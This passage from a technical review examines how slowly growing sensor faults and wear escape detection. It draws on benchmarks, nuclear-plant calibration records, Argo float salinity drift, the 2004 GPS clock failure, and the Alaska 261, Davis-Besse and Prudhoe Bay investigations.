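- a blade-angle sensor that read 10% too high for 48 seconds
- a generator-speed sensor that read 5% too high for 36 seconds
- a power sensor that read 10% too high for 13 seconds

The speed error was smaller than the ordinary variation of the residual, and the power error was brief and fairly small. The detector caught larger abrupt faults, including a 3-degree offset in a blade actuator, within 0.5 to 6.3 seconds. None of the missed faults was slow, so these results show the effects of fault size and model mismatch rather than of slow growth.

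The benchmark run included one drift, in a blade-angle sensor, and the detector reportedly flagged it after 0.1 seconds. At the stated rate of 0.00004 degrees a second, the error was then 0.000004 degrees, about a millionth of the 3-degree offset. Such a small error is very unlikely to have caused the alarm. A misprint in the rate, a side effect of how the simulation inserts the fault, and a chance alarm are all more plausible explanations, so we shouldn't count this as a detected slow fault.

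The detector was also poorly suited to slow faults. It tests for a change that began within the latest 50 samples, which cover about 0.6 seconds at 80 samples a second. A fault that grows over days would barely grow in that time, so the detector could respond only to the fault's accumulated size.

The detector had to tolerate a large mismatch between the model and healthy turbines. Martín Gómez and colleagues set out an ideal theory in which the test statistic for a healthy turbine averages about 6, one for each residual in use. On healthy data it averaged between 166 and 254, depending on the turbine. To keep false alarms rare, they used the highest of the seven turbines' thresholds for all of them, which was about 35 standard deviations above that turbine's healthy average. They had already added variance to some residuals to allow for effects missing from the model. They acknowledge that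 these precautions may hide weak faults.

Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.08% isn't negligible at this sampling rate. If the rate is per sample, about 230 samples an hour would exceed the threshold, though probably in clusters.

A better choice of residual can recover some of the lost sensitivity. Martín Gómez and colleagues cite another detector that compares the angles of a turbine's blades with one another and adds up the differences. It detected the blade-angle error about 12 seconds after the start. Wind and controller commands affect all three blades in similar ways, so much of the mismatch cancels. This works when only one blade's sensor is wrong, and comparisons among redundant sensors or satellites depend on the same condition.

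### Drift in the training data

The detectors above start with a healthy reference. NRC's study of sensor monitoring in nuclear plants also tested a reference that contained a slow fault. The researchers added an artificial drift to one sensor in real plant recordings and trained a model on the result.

They used two groups of sensors. One had three sensors that all measured the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. The other had nine flow and pressure sensors, including a pair that measured steam flow. The training data covered about 104 days at high power. The artificial drift began a third of the way through and grew steadily to three standard deviations of the sensor's signal by the end. The researchers then tested the model on later, healthy data.

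The results for the drifted level sensor were as follows. The smallest detectable drift comes from the auto-sensitivity formula given earlier.

| Measure | Healthy training data | Training data with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the other two level sensors | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Model error, % of sensor range | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| Model uncertainty, % of sensor range | 0.203 | 0.153 |
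| Auto-sensitivity | 0.434 | 0.438 |
| Smallest detectable drift, % of sensor range | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Healthy residuals inside the uncertainty band | 99.5% | 93.9% |

The model's error, uncertainty and smallest detectable drift all improved after the researchers added a fault to the training data. An engineer comparing the two models on any of these measures would have chosen the one trained on the fault. The share of healthy residuals inside the band fell slightly below its 95% target, but in the nine-sensor group it stayed above the target for every sensor. NRC concluded that the only clear warning was a fall in correlation between sensors that should agree, from 0.68 to 0.27 for the steam-flow pair.

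A short calculation shows why correlation works for a drift this large. If the drift covers the last two thirds of the record and ends at k standard deviations, its variance is k²/9 times the variance of the healthy signal. If the drift is also unrelated to the real changes in the signal, a healthy correlation ρ becomes

ρ/√(1 + k²/9)

With k at 3, the formula lowers a correlation of 0.99 to 0.70, close to the measured 0.64. For the steam-flow pair it gives 0.48, well above the measured 0.27, perhaps because the drift happened to run against a real trend in the flow.

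For a drift that ends at one standard deviation, the formula gives a correlation of 0.94 for the level sensors and 0.65 for the steam-flow pair. An engineer might notice the drop in the level sensors, which correlate at 0.98 or better when healthy, but the steam-flow pair's fall from 0.68 to 0.65 would look like ordinary variation. NRC likewise warns that correlation may not reveal smaller drifts and helps only if engineers know in advance which sensors should agree. The study also recommends inspecting the training data by eye, which exposes most drifts when a healthy sensor is available for comparison.

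The same study also tested a related fault, in which a sensor stuck at its average value for half of the training period. In the water-level group, the stuck sensor's correlations with the other sensors fell only to about 0.97 and 0.96. The water level hardly changes at high power, so the stuck sensor still gave nearly the right reading.

Operating outside the range of the training data was much easier to notice than training on a drifted sensor. When the researchers trained the level model on healthy high-power data and then tested it on data that included lower power, its error rose from about 0.1% of the sensor range to about 12%. Its uncertainty rose to roughly 24%, and the smallest drift it could detect rose to about 30%. The model became useless for monitoring, but its high uncertainty was a clear warning, which was absent when the model was trained on a drifted sensor.

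The study shows that a slow fault in training data is easy to overlook. It is less clear how much the fault harms later detection, because the auto-sensitivity hardly changed for either drifted sensor. The fault probably does some harm, because some of the model's stored records now contain the faulty combination, and a later drift of the same kind could match them. The published measures do not settle this, because they cover average behaviour on healthy data and the response to artificial disturbances.

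### Chosen faults on healthy machines

The people who run these tests start the fault when the detector is ready. MITRE's filter had an hour to settle, and the Tennessee Eastman plant runs normally for eight hours before the fault begins. The wind-farm team calibrated its thresholds on 600 seconds of healthy data from the same operating conditions. A machine in service may already be worn when engineers first fit a model to it. That situation is closer to NRC's case, except that nobody has a clean version of the data for comparison.

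They also choose the shape of the fault, usually a straight ramp. Real wear may speed up, level off or pause, and different detection methods have trouble with different shapes. A rate detector would probably miss a fault that grew too slowly to trigger it and then stopped growing, even if the remaining error was large. Tanıl and colleagues showed that the fault that does the most damage for a given amount of evidence isn't generally a ramp. Tests with ramps therefore don't show a detector's worst case, even at the same average drift rate.

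The most important thing these tests leave out is harmless change in the healthy machine. In MITRE's simulations, slower drifts were smaller when the alarm sounded. The theory predicts this result when random noise is the main source of error, and the opposite when the error on a healthy machine varies on the same timescale as the fault.

MITRE's own assumptions give a rough idea of where the order would reverse. Its filter allows each satellite's healthy error to wander by about 23 metres in an hour, while a drift of 0.1 m/s covers 360 metres. By the random-walk formula used earlier, that drift would stand out from the wandering alone after about six minutes, at a size of 37 metres, so the wandering isn't what limits its detection. A drift of 0.01 m/s would need about ten hours and would have grown to roughly 370 metres. The tests included no drift slower than 0.1 m/s, so they didn't reach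 the rates at which the wandering would seriously delay detection.

Kobayashi and Simon's ageing engine doesn't fill the gap either, because the sensor errors they added were sudden. The timescales also differ widely. The wind-turbine faults lasted 10 to 50 seconds and the longest satellite drift went undetected for 40 minutes, whereas the pH sensors described at the start drifted for more than a year. NRC's artificial drift came closest to service conditions, since it grew over about 69 days of real plant operation, but the researchers had first chosen periods from the recordings in which they could see no significant faults.

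## Records of instruments in service

Outside controlled tests, engineers have records only of faults that someone eventually found. Records from nuclear power plants, ocean floats and navigation satellites are detailed enough to show roughly how often instruments go wrong, how large the errors get and what reveals them.

### Scheduled calibration in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants recalibrate their safety-related sensors at refuelling outages, about every 18 to 24 months, according to *Online Sensor Calibration Assessment in Nuclear Power Systems*. Technicians check every channel on the list, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, so the results show fairly directly how often sensors go out of tolerance. NRC cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 calibrated channels needed maintenance. At 5%, a given channel would go out of tolerance about once in 30 to 40 years.

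This figure includes both sudden and slow faults. It excludes sensors that had drifted but were still within tolerance, so it measures how often drift becomes a problem, and drift itself must be more common.

In 2006 the NRC put the cost of a manual calibration at $900 to $2,000. If only one channel in 20 needs work, a plant spends $18,000 to $40,000 to find each one. Even so, a transmitter that goes out of tolerance a month after an outage can stay that way until the next outage.

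### Calibrating only the sensors that drift

With online monitoring, a plant would check its sensors during operation and calibrate only those that seem to have drifted. *Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters* (Hashemian, 2021) describes software that averages the readings of several sensors measuring the same quantity and flags any sensor that deviates from the average by more than a preset limit.

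NRC describes two such limits. The plant schedules a sensor for calibration at the next outage if its deviation exceeds the inner limit, and treats it as inoperable if the deviation exceeds the outer one. The software can smooth the deviations before comparing them with the limits, to reduce noise. "Online" means only that the data come from a running plant. The analysis can happen later on another computer, and that delay hardly matters for a fault that takes months to grow.

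The method's main weakness is drift that the sensors share. If all of them drift together, the average moves with them and none deviates from it. If only some drift together, the software can flag the wrong sensor. Suppose a plant has four sensors and a limit of 0.5% on deviation from their average, and three of the sensors drift upwards by 1%. The average rises by 0.75%, so those three deviate by only 0.25% each, while the healthy sensor deviates by −0.75% and is flagged. Sensors of the same model and age, exposed to the same heat, could plausibly drift in the same direction.

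NRC argues that plants lose nothing here, because manual calibration can't detect a shared drift during operation either. That is true, but during an outage the technician compares each sensor with an outside standard, which would reveal a drift shared by all four.

The remaining protection depends on how the plant staggers its calibrations. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, proposed extending each sensor's calibration interval from one fuel cycle to at most eight years. A plant with four redundant sensors could meet that limit by checking a different one at each two-year outage. Each check would reveal a drift common to all four, so the drift could go unnoticed for about two years rather than eight. Models that predict a sensor's reading from other measured quantities can also reveal shared drift if the sensors measuring those quantities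 are sound.

Sizewell B in Britain has the longest commercial experience described here. Nuclear Engineering International interviewed Rick Rusaw of EPRI, who helped write a 2009 report on the plant's first three fuel cycles with the method, after licence approval in 2003–4. British regulators had required a fully redundant backup control system, so Sizewell B has two to three times as many instruments as an average US plant. The extra instruments suit the method, which needs at least three redundant sensors, and ideally four. The operator first applied it to about 200 transmitters and hoped to extend it to nearly 2,500. EPRI estimated that the method saved five days of outage and $5 million per cycle.

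Those savings show that the plant avoided a lot of unnecessary work. They are weaker evidence that the method catches drift, because the plant would have saved just as much if a few groups of sensors had drifted together unnoticed.

US plants took much longer to adopt it. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the general idea but attached 14 requirements, and it endorsed neither of the two algorithms EPRI had proposed. Plants found some of the requirements too restrictive and expensive, according to the Department of Energy, so they didn't use the method to reduce calibrations. Trials continued anyway. A monitoring system at Palo Verde in Arizona detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed pump seal. In *On-Line Monitoring of Accuracy and Reliability of Instrumentation*, Hashemian, Shumaker and colleagues (2011) analysed data from four reactors at the Farley and North Anna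 plants.

The Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023) records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a new version of the method in August 2021. This version, from Hashemian's company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), covers pressure, level and flow transmitters. In September 2022 the commission met the operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia to discuss using it on two reactors, according to the commission's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022). The commission later approved the change, which AMS describes as the first use of the 2021 method. AMS later listed approvals for six reactor units and requests for 11 more. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so most of them probably still have their transmitters calibrated on a fixed schedule in 2026.

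### Ocean floats that drifted salty

Argo is an international network of floats that sink into the ocean, drift and rise again, measuring temperature, pressure and conductivity on the way. Software calculates salinity from these measurements. Typical seawater has a salinity of about 35 on the practical scale, and Argo aims for an accuracy of 0.01. Manufacturers calibrate the sensors, and many floats are checked again before launch, but ships rarely recover them afterwards.

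In *Argo salinity*, Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023) sorted the network's profiles, each one set of measurements through the depth of the water. These were the results in April 2022.

| Result of evaluation | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|
| Good, with no identifiable bias | 54% |
| Salinity drifted too high, corrected | 10% |
| Salinity drifted too low, corrected | 4% |
| Bad and beyond correction | 12% |
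| Still awaiting evaluation | 20% |

About a third of the Argo profiles that experts had evaluated had something wrong with them. Other malfunctions caused some of these problems, so the share affected by drift is lower, but still well above the nuclear figure. Argo's tolerance is much tighter, at about 0.03% of the reading, and a float's error can keep growing because nobody recalibrates the sensor. About 90% of the corrections were smaller than 0.03.

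Early drift was mostly towards low ("fresh") salinity readings, mainly because sensors became contaminated while floats lay at the surface sending data. Fresh drift affected about 28% of profiles in 2001–02. It became rarer around the time a new satellite link, introduced in 2005, cut the time at the surface from 6–18 hours to about 30 minutes. Oka's *Long-term Sensor Drift Found in Recovered Argo Profiling Floats* measured fresh drift directly by recalibrating recovered floats, whose readings had fallen by 0.0074 to 0.0125. These results, combined with those from an earlier recovery, suggested a drift rate of about 0.004 a year. At that rate, a sensor's error takes about two and a half years to exceed Argo's target.

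Salty drift, in which salinity readings become too high, peaked in 2017–18 at about 17% of the year's profiles. Wong and colleagues count profiles, so their figure doesn't give the share of floats affected. They trace some of the drift to sensors that Sea-Bird Scientific made from 2015 onwards, in which a protective material deteriorated early, but the cause of most salty drift is unknown. Argo (2020), in a notice written in September 2018, shows that the bias became more common in sensors with serial numbers above about 6000. This pattern points strongly to the instrument, because a real change in the ocean would not depend on a sensor's serial number.

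Some sensors drifted much faster. Sea-Bird (2020) describes units built in 2018 whose error exceeded 0.1 after 20 to 40 profiles. Floats usually record a profile every ten days, so these sensors were off by more than ten times Argo's target after about 7 to 13 months. Sea-Bird learned of the problem from a US government laboratory that had seen it at sea. The company changed its manufacturing process in late 2018 and recalled one batch in 2021, but many affected sensors were already in the ocean, according to Argo (2021).

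### A fault that looked like a saltier ocean

When an Argo float's salinity readings rise, its sensor may be faulty, or the float may have drifted into saltier water. To tell which, experts look at deep water, where salinity varies least. They estimate the expected salinity at up to ten temperature levels along the float's path, using nearby measurements from ships and from floats already judged to be good. They subtract these estimates from the float's readings and fit straight-line segments to the differences across many profiles, which smooths out passing ocean features and leaves the slow trend. An expert then decides whether the trend comes from the sensor or the ocean.

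This takes time because detecting a trend requires many profiles. Corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurements. *Accuracy and Long Term Stability Assessment of Inductive Conductivity Cell Measurements* credits these experts, among others, with discovering the large batches of sensors that read too salty.

Until then, the raw readings were public, and many scientists used them. Wong and colleagues cite a comparison of five global salinity products, in which all but the one with stricter quality control showed a false rise after 2015. Scientists can also estimate how much seawater is expanding by subtracting the change in ocean mass, which gravity satellites measure, from the change in sea level. After 2015, this estimate increasingly disagreed with the one from Argo.

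Liu and colleagues (2024) found an unrealistic rise in global salinity in most of the ocean salinity data products they examined, as reported in Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products*. Saltier water is denser, so the false rise by itself implied that sea level was falling by about 1 millimetre a year.

A rough calculation shows why the rise in salinity can't be real. Seawater contracts by about 0.075% for each unit of salinity, so over the top 2,000 metres, a contraction of 1 millimetre corresponds to a salinity increase of about 0.0007. The ocean's total salt hardly changes, so this layer would have to lose about 4 centimetres of fresh water every year to become that much saltier, but sea level is rising by a few millimetres a year.

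An increase of 0.0007 is about 15 times smaller than the accuracy Argo expects of a single float. Averaging thousands of floats makes such a small change measurable, but it doesn't remove drift in a common direction. If 17% of profiles read 0.02 too high, the global average is 0.0034 too high, equal to about five years of the false trend.

### The satellite clock failure of 1 January 2004

A GPS receiver measures its distance from a satellite by timing the signal, so a one-microsecond error in the satellite's clock puts the distance off by about 300 metres. The clock on satellite SVN 23 began to fail at about 18:30 GMT on 1 January 2004. The distance error grew from 1 metre to 500 metres in 150 seconds, according to the FAA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Standard Positioning Service (SPS) Performance Analysis Report* (2004). The error passed 5,000 metres within 700 seconds.

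Two hours later, the satellite was still broadcasting that it was healthy. The official outage record starts at 21:18, almost three hours after the failure began. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, calculated the position errors a simple receiver would have had that day at 21 sites. The table gives the errors at five of these sites.

| Site | Horizontal error, 95% of the day | Largest horizontal error |
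|---|---|---|
| Cold Bay, Alaska | within 3.8 m | 10.8 km |
| Anchorage, Alaska | within 3.4 m | 8.9 km |
| Juneau, Alaska | within 3.7 m | 7.8 km |
| Boston | within 3.8 m | 122 m |
| Seattle | within 3.6 m | 5.1 m |

The 95% figures look normal everywhere because they leave out the worst 72 minutes of the day. The kilometre-scale errors must have lasted less than that at each site. They ended when the receiver lost track of the satellite or rejected its signal as too poor. The calculation assumed a receiver that doesn't check satellites against one another. With enough other satellites in view, a receiver that makes this check could have excluded SVN 23 much sooner.

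The SVN 23 failure is a marginal example of a slow fault. The error started near zero but grew by an average of 3.3 metres a second over the first 150 seconds, so it would have looked like ordinary error for only a few seconds. The fastest drift in MITRE's simulations was 2 metres a second. A SatSleuth account divides GPS failures into sudden ones, almost always in the clock hardware, and "insidious" ones that take a day or more to become evident. SVN 23 clearly belongs with the sudden ones. Several ground receivers at known positions were tracking the satellite and the error was obvious in their data, so the long delay before the warning had little to do with how hard the fault was to detect. The official record of the outage ends on 20 January. The satellite used a different identifying code from 2008 and left service in January 2016, according to Chronos' *26 January 2016 GPS Event* (2016).

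### What exposed the faults

Of the faults here, only the satellite clock fault showed clearly in a running residual within minutes, and it was also by far the fastest. Technicians found the drifting nuclear sensors by applying known inputs on a schedule. Argo's experts used a residual, but they calculated it against measurements from ships and other floats, so a drifting sensor was unlikely to affect the reference it was compared with.

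The time it took to discover slow faults depended mostly on when people made the comparison. Discovery took up to 18 to 24 months for nuclear sensors and typically 12 to 18 months for floats. A fault in a sensor that drifted twice as fast would often have taken just as long to discover. The delays calculated earlier for statistical detectors apply only where someone runs a detector continuously and acts on its output.

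Reference data can also become less independent of the floats they are used to check. Argo updates its reference data about once a year to keep up with the changing ocean, and some of the data come from floats that experts have judged to be good. If the experts miss a small drift in one float, its readings can enter the reference for others. Ship data limit this problem, but they are sparse. Another safeguard is to put sensors of different designs on the same float, since they are less likely to share a manufacturing fault. Thierry (2025) tested this arrangement on four deep-diving floats, each with two or three instruments, to compare how accurate the designs were at sea.

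### Faults that nobody counted

All these records leave out faults that nobody found, and the slowest and smallest faults are the most likely to be missing. The nuclear calibration records probably have the least bias of the three, because technicians check every listed channel against an outside standard. The technicians could still miss a fault that appears only at operating temperature and pressure.

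Wong and colleagues compared the best corrected Argo data with ship measurements and found an average difference of only 0.0003. But only about 20% of the profiles had a ship measurement close enough to use, even though the comparison allowed measurements up to 3 degrees away and 15 years apart. The experts who corrected the Argo data had also used the same ship data to make the corrections. Wong and colleagues think that many small offsets remain uncorrected, because strong drift is easier to identify than a mild, steady error.

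The GPS records can miss even an enormous fault. The FAA's routine range statistics for early 2004 came from a single site in Atlantic City, where the largest error was 24.9 metres, and on that basis every satellite met its specification. The same report lists SVN 23's outage in a table but describes the clock failure only in an appendix. Heng, Gao and colleagues, in *Innovation*, later searched 397 million navigation messages from 2000 to 2010 for errors and also missed the failure, because their reference clock data had no values for that satellite on that day. Reference data may be missing more often when a clock malfunctions, which would hide the errors the search was meant to find.

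The count also depends on the definition of a fault. Heng and colleagues found 1,256 potential anomalies using the 2008 tolerance, which can be as tight as about 11 metres, but only 374 using the older one, which was never below 30 metres. A slow error that levelled off at 10 metres would appear in neither count. Bad records can inflate the total too. Standard combined data files, used in place of the team's own cleaned version, gave about 11 hours of false anomalies for every hour of real ones.

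Online monitoring could make the nuclear record less complete. If technicians calibrate only the sensors that the software flags, they will rarely discover a drift that it missed. Plants could track these misses by also calibrating a random sample of unflagged sensors. If about 300 sampled sensors were all within tolerance, plants could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged sensors are out of tolerance. A plant that checked ten per outage would need 30 outages, or 45 to 60 years, to check that many, so plants would need to pool their results.

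## Accident investigations of slow degradation

Service records show how large a slow fault became before someone found it, but they seldom show how people interpreted the early signs. Accident investigators interview the people involved and read their logs, so they can often establish whether the evidence of a fault went undetected or people saw it and discounted it.

A fault can go undetected because its effects stay within the normal range or because nobody takes a measurement while it grows. People can also see an abnormal reading and attribute it to something harmless. A more sensitive detector can reveal a fault within the normal range, and more frequent checks can catch one that grows between measurements, but neither helps much if people explain away the result.

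### Flight 261: wear between two checks

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 airliner, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. On the MD-83, a long screw turning in a bronze nut sets the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail that controls pitch. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), concludes that the nut's threads wore away for lack of grease. About 90% of their thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off.

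Mechanics monitor this wear by measuring end play, the distance the screw can move within the nut when they reverse the load on it. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of end play, and the limit is 0.040 inches (about 1 mm). Normal wear adds about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours.

On 27 September 1997, when the aircraft had flown 17,699 hours, a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches, at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later another shift repeated the check five times and got 0.033 inches each time. The lead mechanic had already crossed out the planned replacement, and the aircraft returned to service. He told investigators that the first reading had been within the limit, so there had been no defect to report.

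Neither reading indicated rapid wear. If the nut started with 0.007 inches of play, a reading of 0.033 implies average wear of 0.0015 inches per 1,000 hours, close to the 0.0013 that MD-80 operators had reported in 1991. However, the mechanic who took part in the first check said he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old. The inspector was concerned about the two years until the next check, with good reason. Even at the normal rate, a nut at 0.033 inches would pass the limit after 7,000 hours, and the next check was due after about 9,550.

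The five matching readings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because any systematic error in the tool or set-up would have affected all five. In 2002, mechanics checking two other Alaska aircraft repeated the measurement about six and eight times and got 0.001 inches every time, because they had applied the load in the wrong direction. In 1997 the airline had only one fixture for applying the load. The NTSB concluded that the airline had made it in-house, and found that similar fixtures could give readings up to 0.005 inches too low. It could not determine whether such an error affected the 1997 check.

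After the accident, the NTSB analysed 3,174 end-play readings from 1,493 aircraft. Normal wear between checks was about 0.002 inches, so successive readings on the same aircraft should have agreed closely. The correlation was 0.55 between the first and second readings and 0.42 between the second and third. Correlations can be low because most aircraft have similar wear, but the study also found errors of up to 0.030 inches in either direction. The difference between 0.040 and 0.033 inches was well within that error.

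The aircraft flew almost 9,000 hours between the 1997 check and the crash, and the nut wore at an average of 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours, 12 times the normal rate. The table shows how much wear different check intervals would allow at each rate.

| Interval between end-play checks | Flight hours | Wear at the normal rate | Wear at the accident aircraft's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines, 1985 | 5,000 | 0.005 in | 0.060 in |
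| Alaska Airlines, 1988 | about 6,400 | 0.006 in | 0.077 in |
| Alaska Airlines, 1996 | about 9,550 | 0.010 in | 0.115 in |
| Manufacturer's advice in 1996 | 7,000 or 7,200 | 0.007 in | 0.084 or 0.086 in |
| Required after the accident | 2,000 | 0.002 in | 0.024 in |

The threads begin to give way at about 0.093 inches of wear. If the nut had worn steadily from 0.033 inches at the rate seen in the accident, it would have reached that point after about 5,000 hours. Under the 1985 interval, the next check would have come just before that point. Under the manufacturer's interval, it would have come later, but still at least 1,800 hours before the crash. These figures are only a guide because the real wear rate probably varied.

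Alaska Airlines did the end-play check at every second major maintenance visit, so lengthening the time between visits also delayed the check, though the airline never decided that the check itself could safely wait longer. To justify the 1996 extension, it reviewed the maintenance records of five aircraft but did not consider the end-play check separately. It also set the interval in months while flying its aircraft for more hours each month. The accident aircraft's next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash.

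The airline had also extended the greasing interval, from 500 flight hours in 1987 to about 2,550. In laboratory tests, ungreased metal wore roughly ten times as fast as greased metal. The longer greasing interval made rapid wear more likely, and mechanics had fewer chances to find it because the checks were further apart.

Mechanics had checked this aircraft for wear in 1993 and 1995, but until July 2000 operators did not have to record readings that were within limits. Keeping the earlier readings might have helped, because calculating a wear rate requires at least two.

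No instrument on board measured thread wear, so no alarm could warn the crew of it. The first sign in flight was the stabilizer jamming during the climb. Nine days after the crash, inspectors found metal shavings on two more of the airline's MD-83s, each of which had flown only about 10,000 hours. Their end play was about 0.055 and 0.052 inches.

### Davis-Besse: a leak below the limit

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head that closes the top of the reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the water leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the head, and the acid corroded the steel around it.

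The cavity went through the full 6.63 inches of steel, down to a thin stainless-steel lining. FirstEnergy's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the operator's own analysis, gives the lining's average thickness as about 0.3 inches. The lining held the reactor's pressure, although it was not designed to. FirstEnergy concluded that the corrosion had probably gone on for several years.

Operators tracked unidentified leakage, which is water lost from the cooling system that they couldn't trace to a known source, and the limit was 1 gallon per minute. A separate rule allowed no leakage through the metal wall of the cooling system, and a leak through a cracked nozzle would have broken it. But a calculation of missing water can't show where the water went, so a forbidden leak through a nozzle looked the same as a permitted one from a valve. The NRC adds that boric acid can eat away about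 4 inches of steel a year at leak rates too small for the plant's systems to measure directly. Such a leak is smaller than the minimum detectable fault but causes severe damage.

Unidentified leakage rose about tenfold in the last four months of 1998. In April 1999 it passed 0.75 gallons per minute, a level the plant itself had set as a sign of trouble, but it stayed below the official limit.

Staff had a plausible explanation for the rise in unidentified leakage. In October 1998, engineers had altered the pipework of two safety relief valves so that any water leaking past them would count as unidentified. After they restored the pipework in May 1999, leakage fell below 0.3 gallons per minute, so the valves had probably caused much of the rise. But leakage was still three to five times its average for 1995 to 1998. The valves could not explain the remaining excess, and staff did not investigate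 it vigorously.

Boric acid also coated the coolers that circulate air around the reactor building. Staff cleaned them in November 1998 and another 27 times by May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which sample the building's air to detect leaks, clogged with boric acid and iron oxide. The monitors went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.

Staff treated the clogging as a maintenance problem. They moved the monitors' sampling points, installed extra air filters and later removed the part of the monitor that clogged most easily. They also got permission to keep the plant running with fewer working monitors. These measures made the monitors less useful for detecting leaks, which was their purpose.

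Staff could have tested the usual explanation for the clogging, which was that the relief valves were leaking. If the valves had been the only cause, the clogging should have stopped after they were repaired in May 1999, but the coolers needed cleaning twice more before the next refuelling outage. The valves also leaked steam, which carries much less boron than the cooling water, so the NRC considers them an unlikely cause of so much clogging.

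Staff also found boric acid on the reactor head and blamed leaking flanges above it, a known problem in plants of this design. But inspectors found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. Some deposits were red or brown, a sign of corroding steel. In 2000, inspectors described "mountains" of boric acid on the head, and cleaning crews left some of it in place.

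Poor access made the damage harder to find. In 1996, an engineer estimated that inspectors could see only 50 to 60% of the head, and the hidden part was the centre. In 1990, the plant had considered cutting larger openings, but it put off the work for more than a decade.

The discovery came from an inspection unrelated to the plant's own leakage readings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked operators to inspect their nozzles after finding serious nozzle cracks at another plant. While Davis-Besse workers were repairing a cracked nozzle, it tipped sideways, so they examined the metal beside it.

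### Prudhoe Bay: four days of warnings

On 2 March 2006, a BP worker discovered oil leaking from a pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. According to *Internal pipe corrosion blamed for Prudhoe Bay spill* (Clark, 2006), corrosion inside the pipe had made a quarter-inch hole where it ran through a buried culvert at a caribou crossing. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's final count put the spill at 212,252 gallons (*GC-2 Oil Transit Line Release*, 2006).

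The pipeline had a mass-balance leak detector. Petroleum News explains that meters measured the oil entering one end and leaving the other, and an alarm was supposed to sound if the daily flow unexpectedly fell by 1% or more. The difference between the meter readings is a simple residual.

Shutting the line cut production by about 95,000 barrels a day. If that was the normal flow, the leak detector's threshold was 950 barrels, or about 40,000 gallons, a day. A five-day leak would have averaged about 42,000 gallons a day, just above the threshold. The same volume leaking over a month would have averaged about 7,000 gallons a day, or 0.18% of the flow, far too little for the system to detect reliably.

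Accounts differ on whether the leak detection system responded. A state official said the system couldn't detect a leak from a quarter-inch hole (*BP Prudhoe Bay oil leak cleanup completed*, 2006). A federal order also cited the system's "ineffectiveness" (D'Oro, *BP mulls options following federal order*, 2006). But a joint investigation by BP and the state found that the system had given warnings on four consecutive days in the week before the leak was discovered. Field workers took them for false alarms, according to an Anchorage Daily News report carried by Grist. The investigators also found that the oil had leaked for at least five days "and probably much longer".

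Both accounts could be largely right. A leak somewhat below 1% would not cross the threshold by itself, but it could on days when metering errors added to it. The leak may also have grown. In either case, the evidence was probably below the threshold at first and above it by the final week.

The line's history helps explain the workers' judgement. A BP spokesman, quoted in a news report in the Alaska Legislature's files, said nobody could remember a leak from a Prudhoe Bay crude oil transit line in the previous 30 years. BP also said after the spill that it wanted to reduce false alarms. When leaks are that rare, dismissing a single warning is usually correct. Four in a row are stronger evidence of a leak, though a faulty meter could also produce warnings for days. The workers needed a way to tell a faulty meter from a leak, such as a second measurement or an inspection of the line.

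Better equipment might have helped detect the leak. Four years earlier, the state had fined BP $300,000 and ordered it to install an accurate leak-detection system (Loy, 2006, *Prudhoe Bay oil leak escaped monitor*). According to Petroleum News, the local government had told the state that available detectors could perform more than twice as well as state rules required. With more accurate meters and a threshold of 0.5%, the detector would have detected an average loss of about 20,000 gallons a day. That would have been enough to reveal this spill if it lasted less than about 11 days.

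A mass-balance detector can reveal corrosion only after it makes a hole. To find it earlier, operators send a "smart pig", an instrument that records defects as it travels through the pipe. After the spill, federal regulators ordered such inspections, then learned that workers would first have to remove large deposits from the pipes. This suggests that BP had not recently inspected the lines with a smart pig. In August 2006, BP found serious corrosion in a second Prudhoe Bay line and shut it down, according to a U.S. House hearing.

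### Which failures the cases support

Flight 261 is mainly a case of checks that were too infrequent for the rate of wear. The 1997 readings were within the limit, and a more accurate measurement would have revealed the danger only if the rapid wear had already begun or the true end play was over the limit. Nobody knows when the rapid wear began, though the NTSB established that it lasted longer than the four months between the last scheduled greasing and the crash. A check halfway through the 28 months between the 1997 readings and the crash would have had a much better chance of finding it. Cancelling the nut's replacement also contributed, since a new nut would have started with almost no wear.

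The leakage at Davis-Besse was always within the official limit, but it was far outside the plant's own historical range, and staff discounted it. The limit was at least ten times the plant's usual leakage, so it was a poor guide to whether something had changed. The clogged filters and growing deposits were also plainly abnormal, which makes Davis-Besse the clearest of the three cases of discounted evidence.

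At Prudhoe Bay, a coarse threshold probably delayed the first warning. Workers then discounted the warnings, which let the leak continue for several more days.

In none of these cases did people measure the right quantity often enough and still get readings within the normal band until the fault caused serious damage. The cases therefore only partly support the idea that slow faults are dangerous because detectors can't distinguish them from model error. That difficulty helps explain why the evidence was ambiguous, but the damage became severe because people checked too seldom or accepted a harmless explanation without testing it.

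### Cases chosen by their outcome

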